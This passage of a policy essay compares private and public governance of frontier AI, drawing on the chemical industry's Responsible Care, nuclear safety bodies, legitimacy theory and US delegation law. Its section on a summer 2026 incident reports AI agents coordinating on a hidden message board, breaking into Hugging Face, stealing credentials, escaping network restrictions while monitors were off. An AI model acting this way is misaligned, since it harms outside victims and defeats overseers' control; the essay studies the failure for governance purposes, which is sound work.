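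The same economists estimated that membership raised a plant's toxicity-weighted pollution by 15.9%, about as much as an average plant cut in four years. Membership most likely affected accidents differently because a company pays for much of an explosion itself, in ruined equipment and lost production, and can't hide it, whereas neighbours bear most of the harm from routine pollution. In terms of the compliance condition, accidents combine a high chance of exposure with a large loss, and pollution does not. If AI developers behave similarly, self-regulation should do more to prevent models from deleting customers' files than to prevent them from occasionally helping criminals.

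The association made outside certification compulsory from 2005. *Third-Party Certification and the Effectiveness of Voluntary Pollution Abatement Programs* (Vidovic, Delgado and Khanna, 2019) found that this had no discernible effect on emissions at 821 plants. *The effects of third party certification on voluntary self-regulation of accidents* (Li, Khanna and Vidovic, 2018) found no significant effect on accidents at 1,136 facilities. Certification should have helped according to Tuck School of Business' *The Promise and Peril of Industry Self-Regulation*, in which King lists impartial checks among the features of effective programmes, along with an outside threat and a forum for making new rules. The certifiers examined how companies managed their plants, much as an ISO/IEC 42001 certifier does. The auditors in Gujarat, who did make a difference, measured the pollution itself and reported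 it to a regulator.

Responsible Care helped the chemical industry's reputation. Barnett and King, in *Good Fences Make Good Neighbors*, found that one company's accident did less harm to other chemical companies after the programme began. King and Lenox warn that a shared code can act as a "smoke screen" that makes good and bad companies look alike. A joint pledge by AI developers could have the same effect if nobody publishes what each signatory does.

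### The Institute of Nuclear Power Operations

American power companies founded the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations (INPO) in 1979, after the partial meltdown at Three Mile Island. Every company licensed to run or build a commercial reactor in the United States has belonged to it since. INPO describes its methods in a chapter of the *Tenth National Report for the Convention on Nuclear Safety* by the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC), the federal agency that licenses reactors.

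INPO inspects each plant with teams that include staff from other power companies. The teams judge the plant against standards that are often stricter than federal rules, and give it an overall numerical score. INPO keeps the reports confidential so that plant staff will speak frankly. If a company doesn't fix a serious problem, INPO's chief executive takes it up with the company's chief executive, then with its board, and can finally suspend its membership. The industry's mutual insurer also receives the reports, and the results affect what members pay for cover. James Ellis, a former head of INPO, lists grades, industry pressure and insurance rates among the things that hold members accountable.

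Power companies accept this partly because a disaster at one plant would hurt all of them. The title of Rees's *Hostages of Each Other*, the standard account of how INPO changed the industry, describes this incentive well. According to a federal notice reposted by InsuranceNewsNet, a licensee can owe up to $131,056,000 for an accident at any operating plant in the country, even one it has no connection to.

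The Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) contributed more to the success of the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations (INPO) than Claims Journal's *Nuclear Safety Model May Prove Useful for Oil Industry* (2010) suggests. The article credited the involvement of chief executives and tough private reviews, not federal authority or penalties. King and Lenox report that INPO twice showed the NRC its assessment of a plant, and that the NRC shut one of the two plants. In 1987 the NRC also closed the Peach Bottom plant in Pennsylvania, where operators had slept on duty. INPO had criticised the plant's management for years with little result, but its criticism after the closure helped to force out the company's top executives.

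The industry's record since 1979 is good. A year after Three Mile Island, American reactors produced about 60% of the power they could have. By 2010 the figure was above 90%, and INPO now reports a similar measure above 93%, with radiation doses and workplace accidents near record lows. Output is only an indirect sign of safety, though, and companies have commercial reasons to increase it. A better sign is that there hasn't been another meltdown. American commercial reactors had run for roughly 500 reactor-years by 1979, with one partial meltdown at Three Mile Island, and have run for about 4,500 since. At the earlier rate, there would have been about nine more meltdowns.

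The earlier accident rate is hard to estimate from one accident, but reactors very probably became safer. It is impossible to tell from the record how much of the improvement came from INPO, because every operator joined, leaving no comparison group, and the NRC tightened its own rules in the same years.

A count of accidents also leaves out near misses. In 2002, workers at the Davis-Besse plant in Ohio found that leaking acid had eaten through the reactor's steel lid down to a thin inner lining. Lochbaum (2017) writes that a breach could have caused an accident worse than Three Mile Island, and that managers had repeatedly delayed cleaning and inspection because of cost and pressure to restart. The plant was a member of INPO and had NRC inspectors on site, but neither body noticed the damage in time.

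### What INPO had that Responsible Care lacked

King and Lenox attribute INPO's greater success to its smaller membership, weaker competition between members and the NRC's role as a "regulatory gorilla in the closet". Evidence on accidents and certification suggests that success also depends on other conditions.

| Condition | Nuclear operators | Responsible Care in the 1990s | Frontier AI in 2026 |
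|---|---|---|---|
| Every company that could do serious harm takes part | Yes | No, about 160 companies by 1996 | No, even the widest pledges miss some developers |
| Members compete little with each other | Yes, for most of INPO's history | No | No |
| One company's accident costs the others money | Yes, by law | Somewhat, through reputation | Somewhat, through reputation and new rules |
| Skilled outsiders inspect on site | Yes | No | At Anthropic and OpenAI, on negotiated terms |
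| A bad result has consequences | Yes, including higher premiums | Rarely | Mostly bad publicity |
| A regulator can step in before harm occurs | Yes | Partly, under pollution law | In the EU since August 2026; hardly at all in the United States |
| People agree on how to measure results | Mostly | For emissions and accidents | No |

Frontier AI has few companies, like nuclear power, but in most other ways it resembles the chemical industry, and it lacks even the measurements that industry has. Some of these conditions could change. For example, a mutual insurer would make developers pay for each other's accidents, and a statute could give an agency the power to stop a dangerous test.

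Competition would be much harder to change. For decades, most American power companies were local monopolies whose prices the state regulated, so a company that spent more on safety did not lose customers to a careless rival. An AI developer can lose customers this way. After a serious accident at one developer, some customers might stop using AI altogether, but others would switch to its competitors.

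Even INPO may be losing some of its advantages. *The Importance of an Independent Nuclear Safety Regulator* (Bowen and Ponangi, 2026) describes a private discussion among former NRC commissioners and senior staff, in which one participant said that several reactor start-ups disdained INPO and were unwilling to join it. If they build plants without joining, INPO will no longer cover the whole industry.

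### The case for public regulation, and capture

The case for public regulation rests on four powers that private bodies mostly lack:

1. A state can compel companies to disclose information.
2. It can bind companies that would never volunteer.
3. It can punish those that break the rules.
4. Its rules remain in force when a company changes its managers or its mind.

The power to compel disclosure may be the most useful regulatory power. The studies of Responsible Care relied on emissions data that Congress forced companies to publish under a 1986 law passed after the Bhopal disaster. King and Lenox thought a similar study would be almost impossible in many other industries. But a company can still give a regulator very little information, as California's attorney general says OpenAI did in response to his subpoenas.

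States can also stop an activity. In 2018 and 2019, two crashes of Boeing's 737 MAX airliner killed 346 people, and the US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) then grounded the plane for twenty months. No private certifier could have done that. But before the crashes, the FAA had left much of the work of approving the plane to Boeing's employees, and it grounded the plane only after several other countries had done so.

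Public inspectors may lack expertise even in a mature industry such as nuclear power. EFMR's *Cumulative Effects of Regulation* quotes a 1997 report by Congress's auditors, in which several current and former Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) inspectors said they could not easily tell a safe plant from an unsafe one. Delay is also common, and the 1997 report criticised the NRC for not getting safety problems fixed promptly.

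Regulatory capture happens when a regulator, public or private, comes to serve the interests of those it regulates. This can happen without bribery. Suppose a lax rule saves six companies $100 million each but costs 100 million people $10 each. The public loses $1 billion and the companies gain only $600 million. Each company has a good reason to hire lobbyists, but hardly anyone will spend a day fighting over $10. Officials may also depend on the industry for data, or hope to work in it later.

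Critics have long accused the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) of being captured by the industry it regulates. *Who the Hell Is Regulating Who*, a report by the watchdog group POGO, quotes an NRC official who said in 1987 that the agency "did not have to buckle to industry pressure". Capture can be worse in private bodies, because a company can usually dismiss its auditor but not its public regulator. Credit-rating agencies are an example of this risk, because the companies they rated chose them. Public agencies also tend to leave more of a paper trail, which helps outsiders notice capture.

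Public regulation can remain in place when a company's management changes, but it may not survive an election. President Biden's 2023 executive order required developers of the most powerful models to report their safety tests to the government, and President Trump revoked it on his first day back in office in January 2025. Later that year, after the White House changed its AI policy, the Federal Trade Commission set aside its own order against Rytr, a company whose AI tool could write fake customer reviews.

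The NRC has come under similar pressure. Bowen and Ponangi report that in 2025 the government removed a commissioner, the agency's top manager and its general counsel. They also report that an administration official told the agency to "rubber-stamp" designs that another department had already approved. One participant in their discussion did not expect immediate danger but thought that today's decisions could cause problems later, after the people who made them had left government. INPO can therefore be less certain that a strong regulator will back it.

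### OpenAI and the Hugging Face break-in

In the incidents of summer 2026, OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face even though OpenAI had more private governance than most companies. It had a published safety framework that covered important internal uses of its models, software that monitored models' reasoning, isolated test environments, incident responders and a board committee with power over safety. Not For Private Gain pieced together the main events from OpenAI's disclosures and other public sources.

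| Date in 2026 | What happened |
|---|---|
| May | Agents working on separate tasks began to communicate on an improvised message board; a team at OpenAI noticed but did not grasp its significance |
| 27 June | Responders linked suspicious activity to a cyber evaluation but advised that stopping it "was not required" |
| 4 July | Agents crashed an internal server; OpenAI rebuilt it, which wiped the message board |
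| 7 July | OpenAI resumed its cyber evaluations, and agents found another way to communicate |
| 11–13 July | About 700 agents took part in an attack on Hugging Face |
| 16 July | Hugging Face, which had reported the attack to law enforcement, disclosed it |
| 20–21 July | OpenAI realised that its own models were responsible, and said so publicly |

The agents ran code on Hugging Face's live servers, stole internal credentials and copied several private collections of code. They also gained administrator access to some of OpenAI's research systems. OpenAI had reasoning monitors that might have caught the problem, but it later acknowledged that they had not run on the evaluations involved.

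Staff had about two months after the message board appeared, and two weeks after the responders' advice, to stop the evaluations. They had, at least in pieces, the knowledge that supporters of private governance rely on, but nobody combined the pieces or had to justify continuing the tests to an outsider. The victim discovered the agents' attack, and OpenAI's own controls did not identify who was behind it until after the victim had gone public. If the victim had been less watchful or less willing to speak out, OpenAI might have learned of the attack much later.

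Models from Anthropic and Meta also got into other organisations' systems after staff accidentally left them without proper isolation. The campaign considers OpenAI's incident the most serious of these, but similar failures at three developers suggest a weakness in how the industry tests its models.

OpenAI then quickly paused some training, extended its monitoring, cut off live internet access during frontier training and admitted outside assessors. No legislature could have ordered all of that within a few months. But these improvements came after the harm, and in September another agent got around the company's network restrictions and reached an outside chatbot.

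### Would a public regulator have done better?

Public law already applied to OpenAI in July 2026, and it did not prevent the break-in. California's SB 53 had been in force for six months. It requires developers to report critical safety incidents, but most of the incident categories involve death or injury, and the break-in caused no reported injuries. The EU's duties were also in force, but the Commission could not enforce them until three weeks after the break-in. The EU's code of practice sets deadlines for reporting serious breaches, but OpenAI could not report the break-in before it knew that its models had carried it out.

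These laws are a poor test of public regulation because neither put an official in a position to stop the evaluations. Charnock and colleagues cite stronger American laws, which provide for on-site inspection in nuclear power, banking and meat production. An inspector at OpenAI with similar powers could have asked in May why separate agents were talking to each other, or insisted after 27 June that the monitors be running before testing continued. The inspector might not have done either, since the NRC's inspectors at Davis-Besse had strong powers and still missed a hole in a reactor lid.

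A second layer of checks helps most when it does not depend on the same information as the first. Suppose private evaluators and a public inspector each miss 30% of dangerous faults. If their mistakes are independent, only 9% of the faults get past both. But suppose a fifth of all faults leave no trace in the company's logs, so both always miss them, and each independently misses one in eight of the rest. Each still misses 30%, but now 21% get past both. A public inspector who could only read the logs of a company whose monitors were off would therefore add little, and would add much more with the power to require working monitors and complete records.

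A public regulator with that power and enough skilled staff would probably have improved the chances of stopping the attack. No country had such a regulator in July 2026, so there is no evidence from AI itself to support a stronger claim.

### Does voluntary action keep laws away?

Private governance could make public regulation less likely by making it seem unnecessary. Neil Malhotra, Benoît Monin and Michael Tomz tested this idea in experiments published in 2019. They described companies' voluntary environmental programmes to voters, activists and government officials, three groups that often call for regulation. Fairly modest programmes reduced support for stricter laws in all three groups. The effect was strongest when every company in the industry took part.

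Voluntary restraint can be a reasonable bargain for both a company and the campaigners who want to regulate it. In 2000 the economists John Maxwell, Thomas Lyon and Steven Hackett modelled companies that restrain themselves just enough to make campaigning for a law not worth the effort. Suppose a law would cut pollution by 100 units, but passing it would take effort that campaigners value as much as a 40-unit cut. Their net gain would be 60, so they would be better off accepting a voluntary cut of 61, and the company would avoid cutting the other 39. But if the company later let its cut shrink to 30, the campaigners would have to start again, perhaps after the public had lost interest.

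Voluntary practice can also become a model for legislation. In the 1960s, the food company Pillsbury helped develop a system for finding hazards in food production for the American space programme. Federal regulators made versions of it compulsory for seafood and meat in the 1990s, and a 2011 law extended a similar approach to most other food factories. In AI, companies wrote safety frameworks voluntarily before SB 53 and New York's RAISE Act made them a legal duty, within about three years of the first framework.

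These examples are compatible with the experiments, because a voluntary programme can delay a law and then shape it once an accident or scandal makes some law likely. Legislators who copy existing practice save time and know that companies can comply, but they may also copy its weaknesses. SB 53 lets each developer choose most of the content of its framework, much as the voluntary pledges did.

Nearly all the leading American developers signed the White House Accord, and such broad participation was the feature that mattered most in the experiments. The accord may therefore reduce pressure for a federal law, although two signatories, OpenAI and Anthropic, have called for one. By early December 2026, no proposal for a mandatory federal safety review had passed since the accord, and the FRONTIER Act was still under revision.

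### How much have public AI rules been enforced?

Regulators enforcing the public rules written specifically for frontier AI have asked many questions but, so far, imposed few known penalties. The European Commission has been questioning developers since August 2026, but a fine could take years. The Commission gained the power to enforce the Digital Services Act against the largest online platforms in August 2023, and it issued its first fine under that law, €120 million against the social network X, in December 2025. At the same pace, the first fine for a general-purpose AI model would come near the end of 2028.

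California's attorney general relied on older laws, not SB 53, when he sued OpenAI over the break-in. *Not For Private Gain* mentions that some critics separately claimed OpenAI violated the state's AI safety laws by releasing GPT-5.3-Codex. No public case under SB 53 is known to have followed. SB 53 may still have influenced companies, for instance by making them keep to their published frameworks, but outsiders can't easily observe that.

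Older laws have sometimes worked faster. At the end of March 2023, Italy's data protection authority ordered OpenAI to stop processing Italians' personal data, and the company blocked ChatGPT in the country. OpenAI restored service about four weeks later, after adding privacy information and an age check. The authority already had a law, a staff and the power to halt a service. ChatGPT was also a public product that anyone could examine, whereas the agents that attacked Hugging Face were running inside a company's own tests.

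## Is private governance legitimate?

A private body might prevent accidents as reliably as a public regulator and still have no right to decide how much danger other people should live with. Whether it has that right is a question of legitimacy. *The Legitimacy of Global Governance Institutions* (Buchanan and Keohane, 2006) calls an institution legitimate in the normative sense if it has the right to rule, and in the sociological sense if people widely believe that it does. Ruling includes making rules and attaching penalties or benefits to them, so a certifier that can withdraw its certification rules in this sense.

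On one view described in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Political Legitimacy*, legitimate authority differs from merely effective authority because it has the right to rule. Effectiveness, acceptance and the right to rule do not always occur together. Responsible Care improved the chemical industry's reputation, although its members cut pollution no faster than other companies. A developer's monitoring might stop every cyberattack without the public hearing of it. A legislature can have the right to set a safety limit and still choose a bad one.

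The right to rule matters because it gives people a reason to follow a rule they disagree with. Suppose an auditor requires two weeks of tests and a developer thinks one week is enough. The developer can stop after one week if the auditor is only giving advice. But if the auditor has the right to set the rule, the developer should test for two weeks while arguing for a change.

### Tests of legitimacy

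In his work on the European Union, the political scientist Fritz Scharpf distinguished two sources of legitimacy. Input legitimacy comes from people taking part in making the rules, directly or through representatives, and output legitimacy comes from rules that solve their problems. Schmidt (2010), in *Democracy and Legitimacy in the European Union Revisited*, added throughput legitimacy, which depends on whether the process between input and output is efficient, and whether the institution is open about its decisions, accountable for them and willing to consult organised groups. Schmidt (2019), in *Is there a deficit of throughput legitimacy in the EU?*, argues that a good process is indispensable but cannot replace participation or results. If a developer chooses a reckless level of risk, carefully documenting how it made the choice does not make that level acceptable.

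Buchanan and Keohane propose three other tests. An institution should not persist in serious injustices, above all violations of human rights. It should provide benefits that no feasible alternative would provide much better. It should also have what they call integrity, which means doing roughly what it claims to do. An institution may fail one of these tests and still be legitimate, but its claim to legitimacy grows stronger with each test it passes. They wrote about bodies such as the World Trade Organization, which states create by agreement, so private companies start with a weaker claim.

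| Test | Question | Frontier AI in late 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Input | Do the people affected have a say? | Very little, except through the laws behind some schemes |
| Throughput | Is the process open and answerable? | Partly; companies publish frameworks but redact much of the evidence |
| Output | Do the results serve people? | Mixed; several pauses and repairs, but also break-ins at other organisations |
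| No serious injustice | Does it respect basic rights, including physical security? | Disputed where a developer knowingly exposes strangers to grave danger |
| Comparative benefit | Would a feasible alternative do much better? | Possibly; the EU has a regulator with real powers, but it has used them only since August |
| Integrity | Does conduct match stated rules? | Often hard to verify; OpenAI's framework was out of date when it first mattered |

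Outsiders often cannot tell whether an institution passes the last three tests. Buchanan and Keohane suggest checking whether it gives critics the information they would need to judge it, which is easier to observe. They would presume that an institution is illegitimate if it persistently refuses to do so.

Black (2008), in *Constructing and contesting legitimacy and accountability in polycentric regulatory regimes*, studies why people accept a regulator, not whether they should. Some think it serves their interests, some approve of its aims or procedures, and some can't imagine doing without it. Acceptance based on interest is the least durable, so a developer that welcomes auditors because its customers demand them may stop welcoming them when the demand ends. Regulators also cultivate acceptance, for instance by linking themselves to organisations that people already trust. A developer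 can gain credibility in the same way by announcing that it is working with a respected evaluator, even if the contract gives the evaluator little access.

### The authorisation argument

The main argument against private governance has three premises and a conclusion:

- **Authorisation:** a decision that exposes people to a grave risk they have not agreed to needs authorisation from those people, directly or through representatives.
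- **Exposure:** whoever decides how much catastrophic risk a frontier model may pose is making such a decision.
- **Accountability:** developers and the bodies they fund answer to owners and clients, not to the people at risk.
- **Conclusion:** developers and the bodies they fund have no right to settle how much catastrophic risk is acceptable.

Setting a risk threshold means deciding how much risk to accept. According to *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (2026), British nuclear regulators treat a risk of death above 1 in 10,000 per plant per year as unacceptable, and one below 1 in a million as broadly acceptable. AI developers mostly set thresholds for what a model can do. *Risk thresholds for frontier AI* (2024) found that companies did not appear to have clear limits on the likelihood and severity of the harm they would accept, and that it was unclear whether their capability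 thresholds kept risk acceptable.

Technical experts can estimate a risk, but they cannot measure how much of it people ought to tolerate. Even the choice of unit involves a value judgement. Suppose a model has a 1 in 10,000 chance each year of causing a disaster that kills a million people, and everyone is equally likely to die in it. The expected toll is 100 deaths a year, but each person's annual risk is about 1 in 80 million. A limit of 1 in a million on each person's annual risk would allow the model, while a limit on the chance of large disasters might forbid it.

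Developers also often judge a model by marginal risk, meaning the risk it adds to some baseline, and they choose different baselines. If each developer compares its new model with the riskiest one on the market and accepts a 10% increase, the risk more than doubles after eight releases, even though nobody approved a doubling.

### How well the premises hold up

The premise that a developer's decisions expose other people to risk is true when the developer permits itself a risk, but not when it takes extra care. A company does not need anyone's permission to withhold its own model. *Final Authority in AI Governance* (2026) argues that developers should have strong authority over releases, because they may see a jump in capability or signs of misuse that their customers could not observe in time. This is a good reason to let a developer veto a release, but not to let it approve one on everybody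 else's behalf, since knowing the size of a risk does not give anyone the right to impose it.

The authorisation premise is too strict if it requires every person's agreement. Every driver puts strangers at risk without asking them. A defender could answer that legislatures have authorised driving on common terms, such as licences and speed limits. But Buchanan and Keohane point out that officials in a modern state make many decisions over which voters have only nominal influence, and that the world has no institutions through which everyone could vote. The premise is more plausible if it requires only that people exposed to a grave risk have an effective way to contest it, even if they cannot all vote on it.

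The accountability premise has some exceptions. METR takes no payment from the developers it evaluates, and the safety committee at OpenAI's foundation has to put the company's mission first. Still, in Buchanan and Keohane's analysis, accountability requires standards, information and the ability to impose sanctions, and the people at risk from a frontier model have little of any of these. Developers write most of the standards and withhold much of the information, and third parties can usually sue only after they have been harmed. Buchanan and Keohane make a similar complaint about the World Bank, which was highly accountable, but to its biggest donors. Making developers more accountable to their investors would not help anyone else.

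So a modified version of the argument succeeds. Companies may set stricter limits than the law requires, but they have no right to decide alone how much catastrophic risk strangers must accept.

### Replies to the argument

Defenders of private governance have five main replies.

| Reply | Premise it answers | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| A legislature can delegate the decision | Accountability | The legislature may leave the real choice to the private body |
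| Affected groups can have seats | Accountability | Someone has to choose who represents them |
| Customers consent by buying | Exposure | Most people at risk are not asked |
| Several centres of power are safer than one | Authorisation | The most lenient centre may set the limit |
| A state that controls AI is dangerous | Authorisation | A company that controls AI is dangerous too |

Delegation is the best of these replies, because it gives private bodies a superior that voters can replace. In Ball's scheme, private regulators would get all their authority from a government commission. At federal level, the commission would include officials such as the director of NIST and members chosen by Congress and the president. But the authorisation is weaker when the instructions are vague. A legislature makes the political decision itself if it sets a maximum yearly chance of mass death and leaves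 the testing to private experts. If it asks only for "acceptable mitigation of risk", as the March 2025 version of SB 813 did, it leaves private experts to decide how much risk is acceptable.

The California Senate Judiciary Committee's *Multistakeholder regulatory organizations* (2025) includes an objection to that wording from a coalition of technology and children's advocates, who wanted much clearer directions before lawmakers gave private entities such decisions. The same version barred the attorney general from changing a private regulator's plan and let each regulator audit its own independence from industry.

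Ball's own reasoning supports the coalition on this point. He argues that weighing one group's interests against society's is a political task for legislatures, and that a central regulator would let politicians avoid that task. But politicians could avoid it just as easily by licensing private bodies and letting them decide how much risk is acceptable.

Giving affected groups seats can work if they also get votes. The Forest Stewardship Council gives its economic, social and environmental groups of members a third of the votes each, so timber companies cannot outvote the other two groups. Nothing similar exists for frontier AI. The Frontier Model Forum's members are six developers, and OpenAI's Safety Advisory Group consists of the company's own leaders. More than 1,000 participants could comment on the EU's code of practice, but thirteen experts drafted it.

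It is also harder to say who should speak for the people at risk from AI, because a catastrophe could affect anyone. Choosing citizens at random would avoid giving the seats to the best-organised groups. In 2023 Anthropic and the Collective Intelligence Project asked about 1,000 Americans to help draft principles for a chatbot's behaviour, but the exercise did not cover how much catastrophic risk the company could take.

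Consent through markets covers even fewer people. Someone who pays for a chatbot may have accepted that it makes mistakes, but a neighbour who never bought it has agreed to nothing. Cancelling doesn't protect the customer from a catastrophe either, because a developer with 100 million customers will not change its plans when it loses one.

The last two replies question whether public authorisation is what people most need. Ball warns that a single regulator of a general-purpose technology would attract lobbying from lawyers, doctors, media companies and other groups whose income AI threatens. He adds that people usually distrust monopolies and should be wary of one on regulation too. For catastrophic risk, however, having several regulators leaves the most lenient one to set the limit if a model needs only one approval, and the strictest if it needs approval from all of them.

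*Who Can Say No?* (2026) favours the power to stop, and compares it to a rocket launch, in which a "no-go" from any station holds the countdown. It also asks every organisation to name who would answer for going ahead despite a serious warning. But vetoes can also block releases that should go ahead. If ten people must each approve a release, and each independently has a 5% chance of wrongly objecting, at least one will wrongly object in about 40% of cases. That rate might be acceptable for preventing a catastrophe but would be absurd for a minor update.

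Fear of state control is reasonable too. A government that controlled the most capable models could use them to watch its citizens or entrench itself. One federal court has found that the US government unlawfully punished Anthropic for its public criticism. These dangers are a strong argument for independent courts, a free press and evaluators who do not work for the executive. They do not give companies the right to set the limit, since a company with the same models would face no elections and fewer constitutional restraints.

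### Rules that smaller rivals cannot meet

Competitors also complain that large developers may help write rules that smaller developers cannot afford to follow, and then present those rules as safety measures.

*Allied Tube & Conduit v. Indian Head* (1988) concerned an electrical code that a private association wrote and most American states and cities adopted. The association was about to approve plastic conduit for wiring when makers of steel conduit recruited 230 people to join and vote against the proposal, which lost by 394 votes to 390. The US Supreme Court held that the steel companies were not immune from antitrust law merely because governments routinely adopted the code.

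There is little evidence on the cost of frontier AI rules. A 2021 study for the European Commission looked at smaller "high-risk" AI systems, such as those used in hiring. It estimated that a company without a quality management system would pay between €193,000 and €330,000 to set one up, and about €71,000 a year to maintain it. The upper estimate for set-up is about a third of annual revenue for a company that earns €1 million a year, but less than 0.1% for one that earns €500 million.

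Evidence from the EU's data protection law suggests that such costs can make a market more concentrated. Garrett Johnson, Scott Shriver and Samuel Goldberg found that websites used 15% fewer outside technology suppliers shortly after the law took effect in 2018. Websites were more likely to keep the biggest suppliers, so the market became 17% more concentrated. This happened under a public law, which suggests that the problem comes from fixed costs as much as from who writes the rules.

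Lawmakers can answer much of this objection with exemptions. California and New York impose their main duties only on developers with more than $500 million in revenue, and the EU's code allows smaller companies simpler ways to comply. Ball also notes that in recent decades large technology companies have rarely lobbied for rules to keep out competitors. He would let start-ups and open-weight developers have their own private regulators.

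Open-weight developers often cannot monitor how their models are used, so a rule that requires monitoring may amount to a ban, even if the paperwork is made cheaper. That would be unfair if the model were no more dangerous than its closed rivals, but a model that could help someone build a biological weapon is just as dangerous when a small company releases it. A rule about results, such as a limit on how often attackers succeed in getting dangerous help, is easier to defend than one that prescribes a large company's methods.

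Incumbents can also dominate the market for auditors. The coalition that opposed SB 813 in 2025 was not sure that any American organisation except the bill's sponsor, Fathom, could meet the bill's requirements.

### The constitutional limit in the United States

American courts restrict how much public power a legislature can hand to private parties. In *Carter v. Carter Coal* (1936), the Supreme Court struck down a law that let the producers of two-thirds of the country's coal and the representatives of more than half the miners jointly set maximum working hours for the whole industry. The Court called this "legislative delegation in its most obnoxious form", because it gave some companies power over competitors whose interests might conflict with theirs.

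Congress then passed a new law under which boards of coal producers proposed minimum prices, and a federal commission could approve, reject or modify them. The Court upheld this arrangement in *Sunshine Anthracite Coal v. Adkins* (1940). It applied the same idea in *FCC v. Consumers' Research* (2025), which concerned a fund that subsidises telephone and internet services. A private company helps to run the fund and forecasts how much money it needs, but the Federal Communications Commission decides what telephone companies must pay. According to the Congressional Research Service (2026), the rule is that a private body may advise as long as federal officials keep the power to decide.

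Courts now disagree about private enforcement, and the test case is horse racing. In 2020 Congress empowered a private corporation, the Horseracing Integrity and Safety Authority, to make and enforce national rules on doping and racetrack safety. The federal appeals court for the Fifth Circuit first objected that the Federal Trade Commission (FTC) had too little control over the corporation's rules. Congress responded by letting the FTC change them.

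In June 2026 the Fifth Circuit (2026) again ruled the racing law unconstitutional, this time because of how the corporation enforces the rules. The judges objected that the corporation could open investigations, demand evidence, carry out searches, impose fines and ask courts for orders "without the FTC's say-so" (TDN, *Fifth Circuit Court of Appeals Reverses District Court Decision on HISA*). The Sixth Circuit, another appeals court, had reached the opposite result in *Oklahoma v. United States* on 17 December 2025 (State Bar of Michigan, *e-Journal Summary*, 2026). In an earlier ruling, it had reasoned that the FTC could control enforcement by writing rules about it. The two courts are again in conflict, according to the Daily Racing Form, and opponents of the law have asked the Supreme Court to step in.

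A cautious federal licensing scheme for AI would let an agency amend the private regulators' standards, and would require the agency to approve any fine or order before it took effect. These safeguards matter for the FRONTIER Act, which would require the largest developers to hire licensed verifiers. The private regulators that Hadfield and Clark propose could collect fines under government authority, which would be risky in the Fifth Circuit unless an agency approved each fine.

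Ball's scheme is safer in one respect, because developers choose to join, whereas the coal law bound companies that had never agreed to it. But his commission would lack broad power to make rules, so it would be hard to show that the private standards are subordinate to a public body. His safe harbor would also stop fraud victims from suing a certified developer, even though the victims had not agreed to the scheme.

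California's SB 813 faces less legal risk, since no developer has to take part and an audit does not bind a court. It is also a state law, so the limits on what Congress may delegate do not apply directly, though states must still provide due process, which was also a basis for *Carter*. California courts generally ask whether the legislature settled the basic policy and provided safeguards against abuse.

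Meeting the constitutional test may make private regulators less useful. If officials must approve every new standard and penalty, a private regulator loses much of the speed that was supposed to be its advantage, and the agency needs enough experts to judge them.

### People outside the country

A law passed in Washington could be fully democratic and still give most of the people at risk no say. About 4% of the world's population lives in the United States, so if a catastrophe could strike anywhere, about 96% of those exposed have no vote there. Buchanan and Keohane see this as a general fault of democracies, whose governments answer to their own citizens and tend to neglect foreigners, including the world's poorest people.

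Private bodies can work across borders, and Ball thinks they do so more readily than governments. He also thinks a successful American scheme could later spread to other countries. But countries that adopt such a standard also adopt its writers' judgement of how much risk is acceptable. Ball holds that every country has the right to decide how it uses AI, except where the harms would be truly catastrophic, and frontier safety frameworks deal with those harms.

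Private bodies can give foreigners a formal say. The Forest Stewardship Council, for example, splits the votes in each of its membership groups equally between members from richer and poorer countries. A developer could take a smaller step by publishing its proposed risk limits with the reasons for them, accepting comments from any country and answering the main objections. American agencies do much the same when they propose rules, and Buchanan and Keohane suggest adapting the practice for global institutions. People abroad still could not force the developer to change its mind, but they could show their own governments what it had refused to consider.

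### Whom the public trusts

Opinion polls measure whether people accept a governing body, not whether it has the right to govern. Most polls that ask who should govern AI also predate the incidents of summer 2026. In a Pew Research Center survey published in April 2025, 59% of American adults had little or no confidence that US companies would develop and use AI responsibly, and 62% had little or no confidence that the US government would regulate it effectively. Americans who distrust the companies therefore do not necessarily want the government in charge.

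In a Gallup survey from the same year, about seven in ten Americans wanted independent experts to test AI systems for safety, far more than wanted the government or the companies to do it. This is encouraging for outside evaluators, but Gallup asked the question without telling people that developers usually choose these evaluators and negotiate what they may see.

In a 2025 Pew survey of 25 countries, a median of 55% of respondents trusted their own country to regulate AI effectively, ranging from 89% in India to 22% in Greece. A median of 53% trusted the European Union to do so, 37% the United States and 27% China. Most frontier developers are American, so the US government is best placed to control them, but many of the people their models could affect live in countries where most of the public does not trust the United States to regulate AI effectively.

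In a survey published in 2025 by the Ada Lovelace Institute and the Alan Turing Institute, 88% of British respondents thought it important that the government or regulators be able to stop the use of an AI product that poses a risk of serious harm. No private evaluator has that power over a frontier developer.
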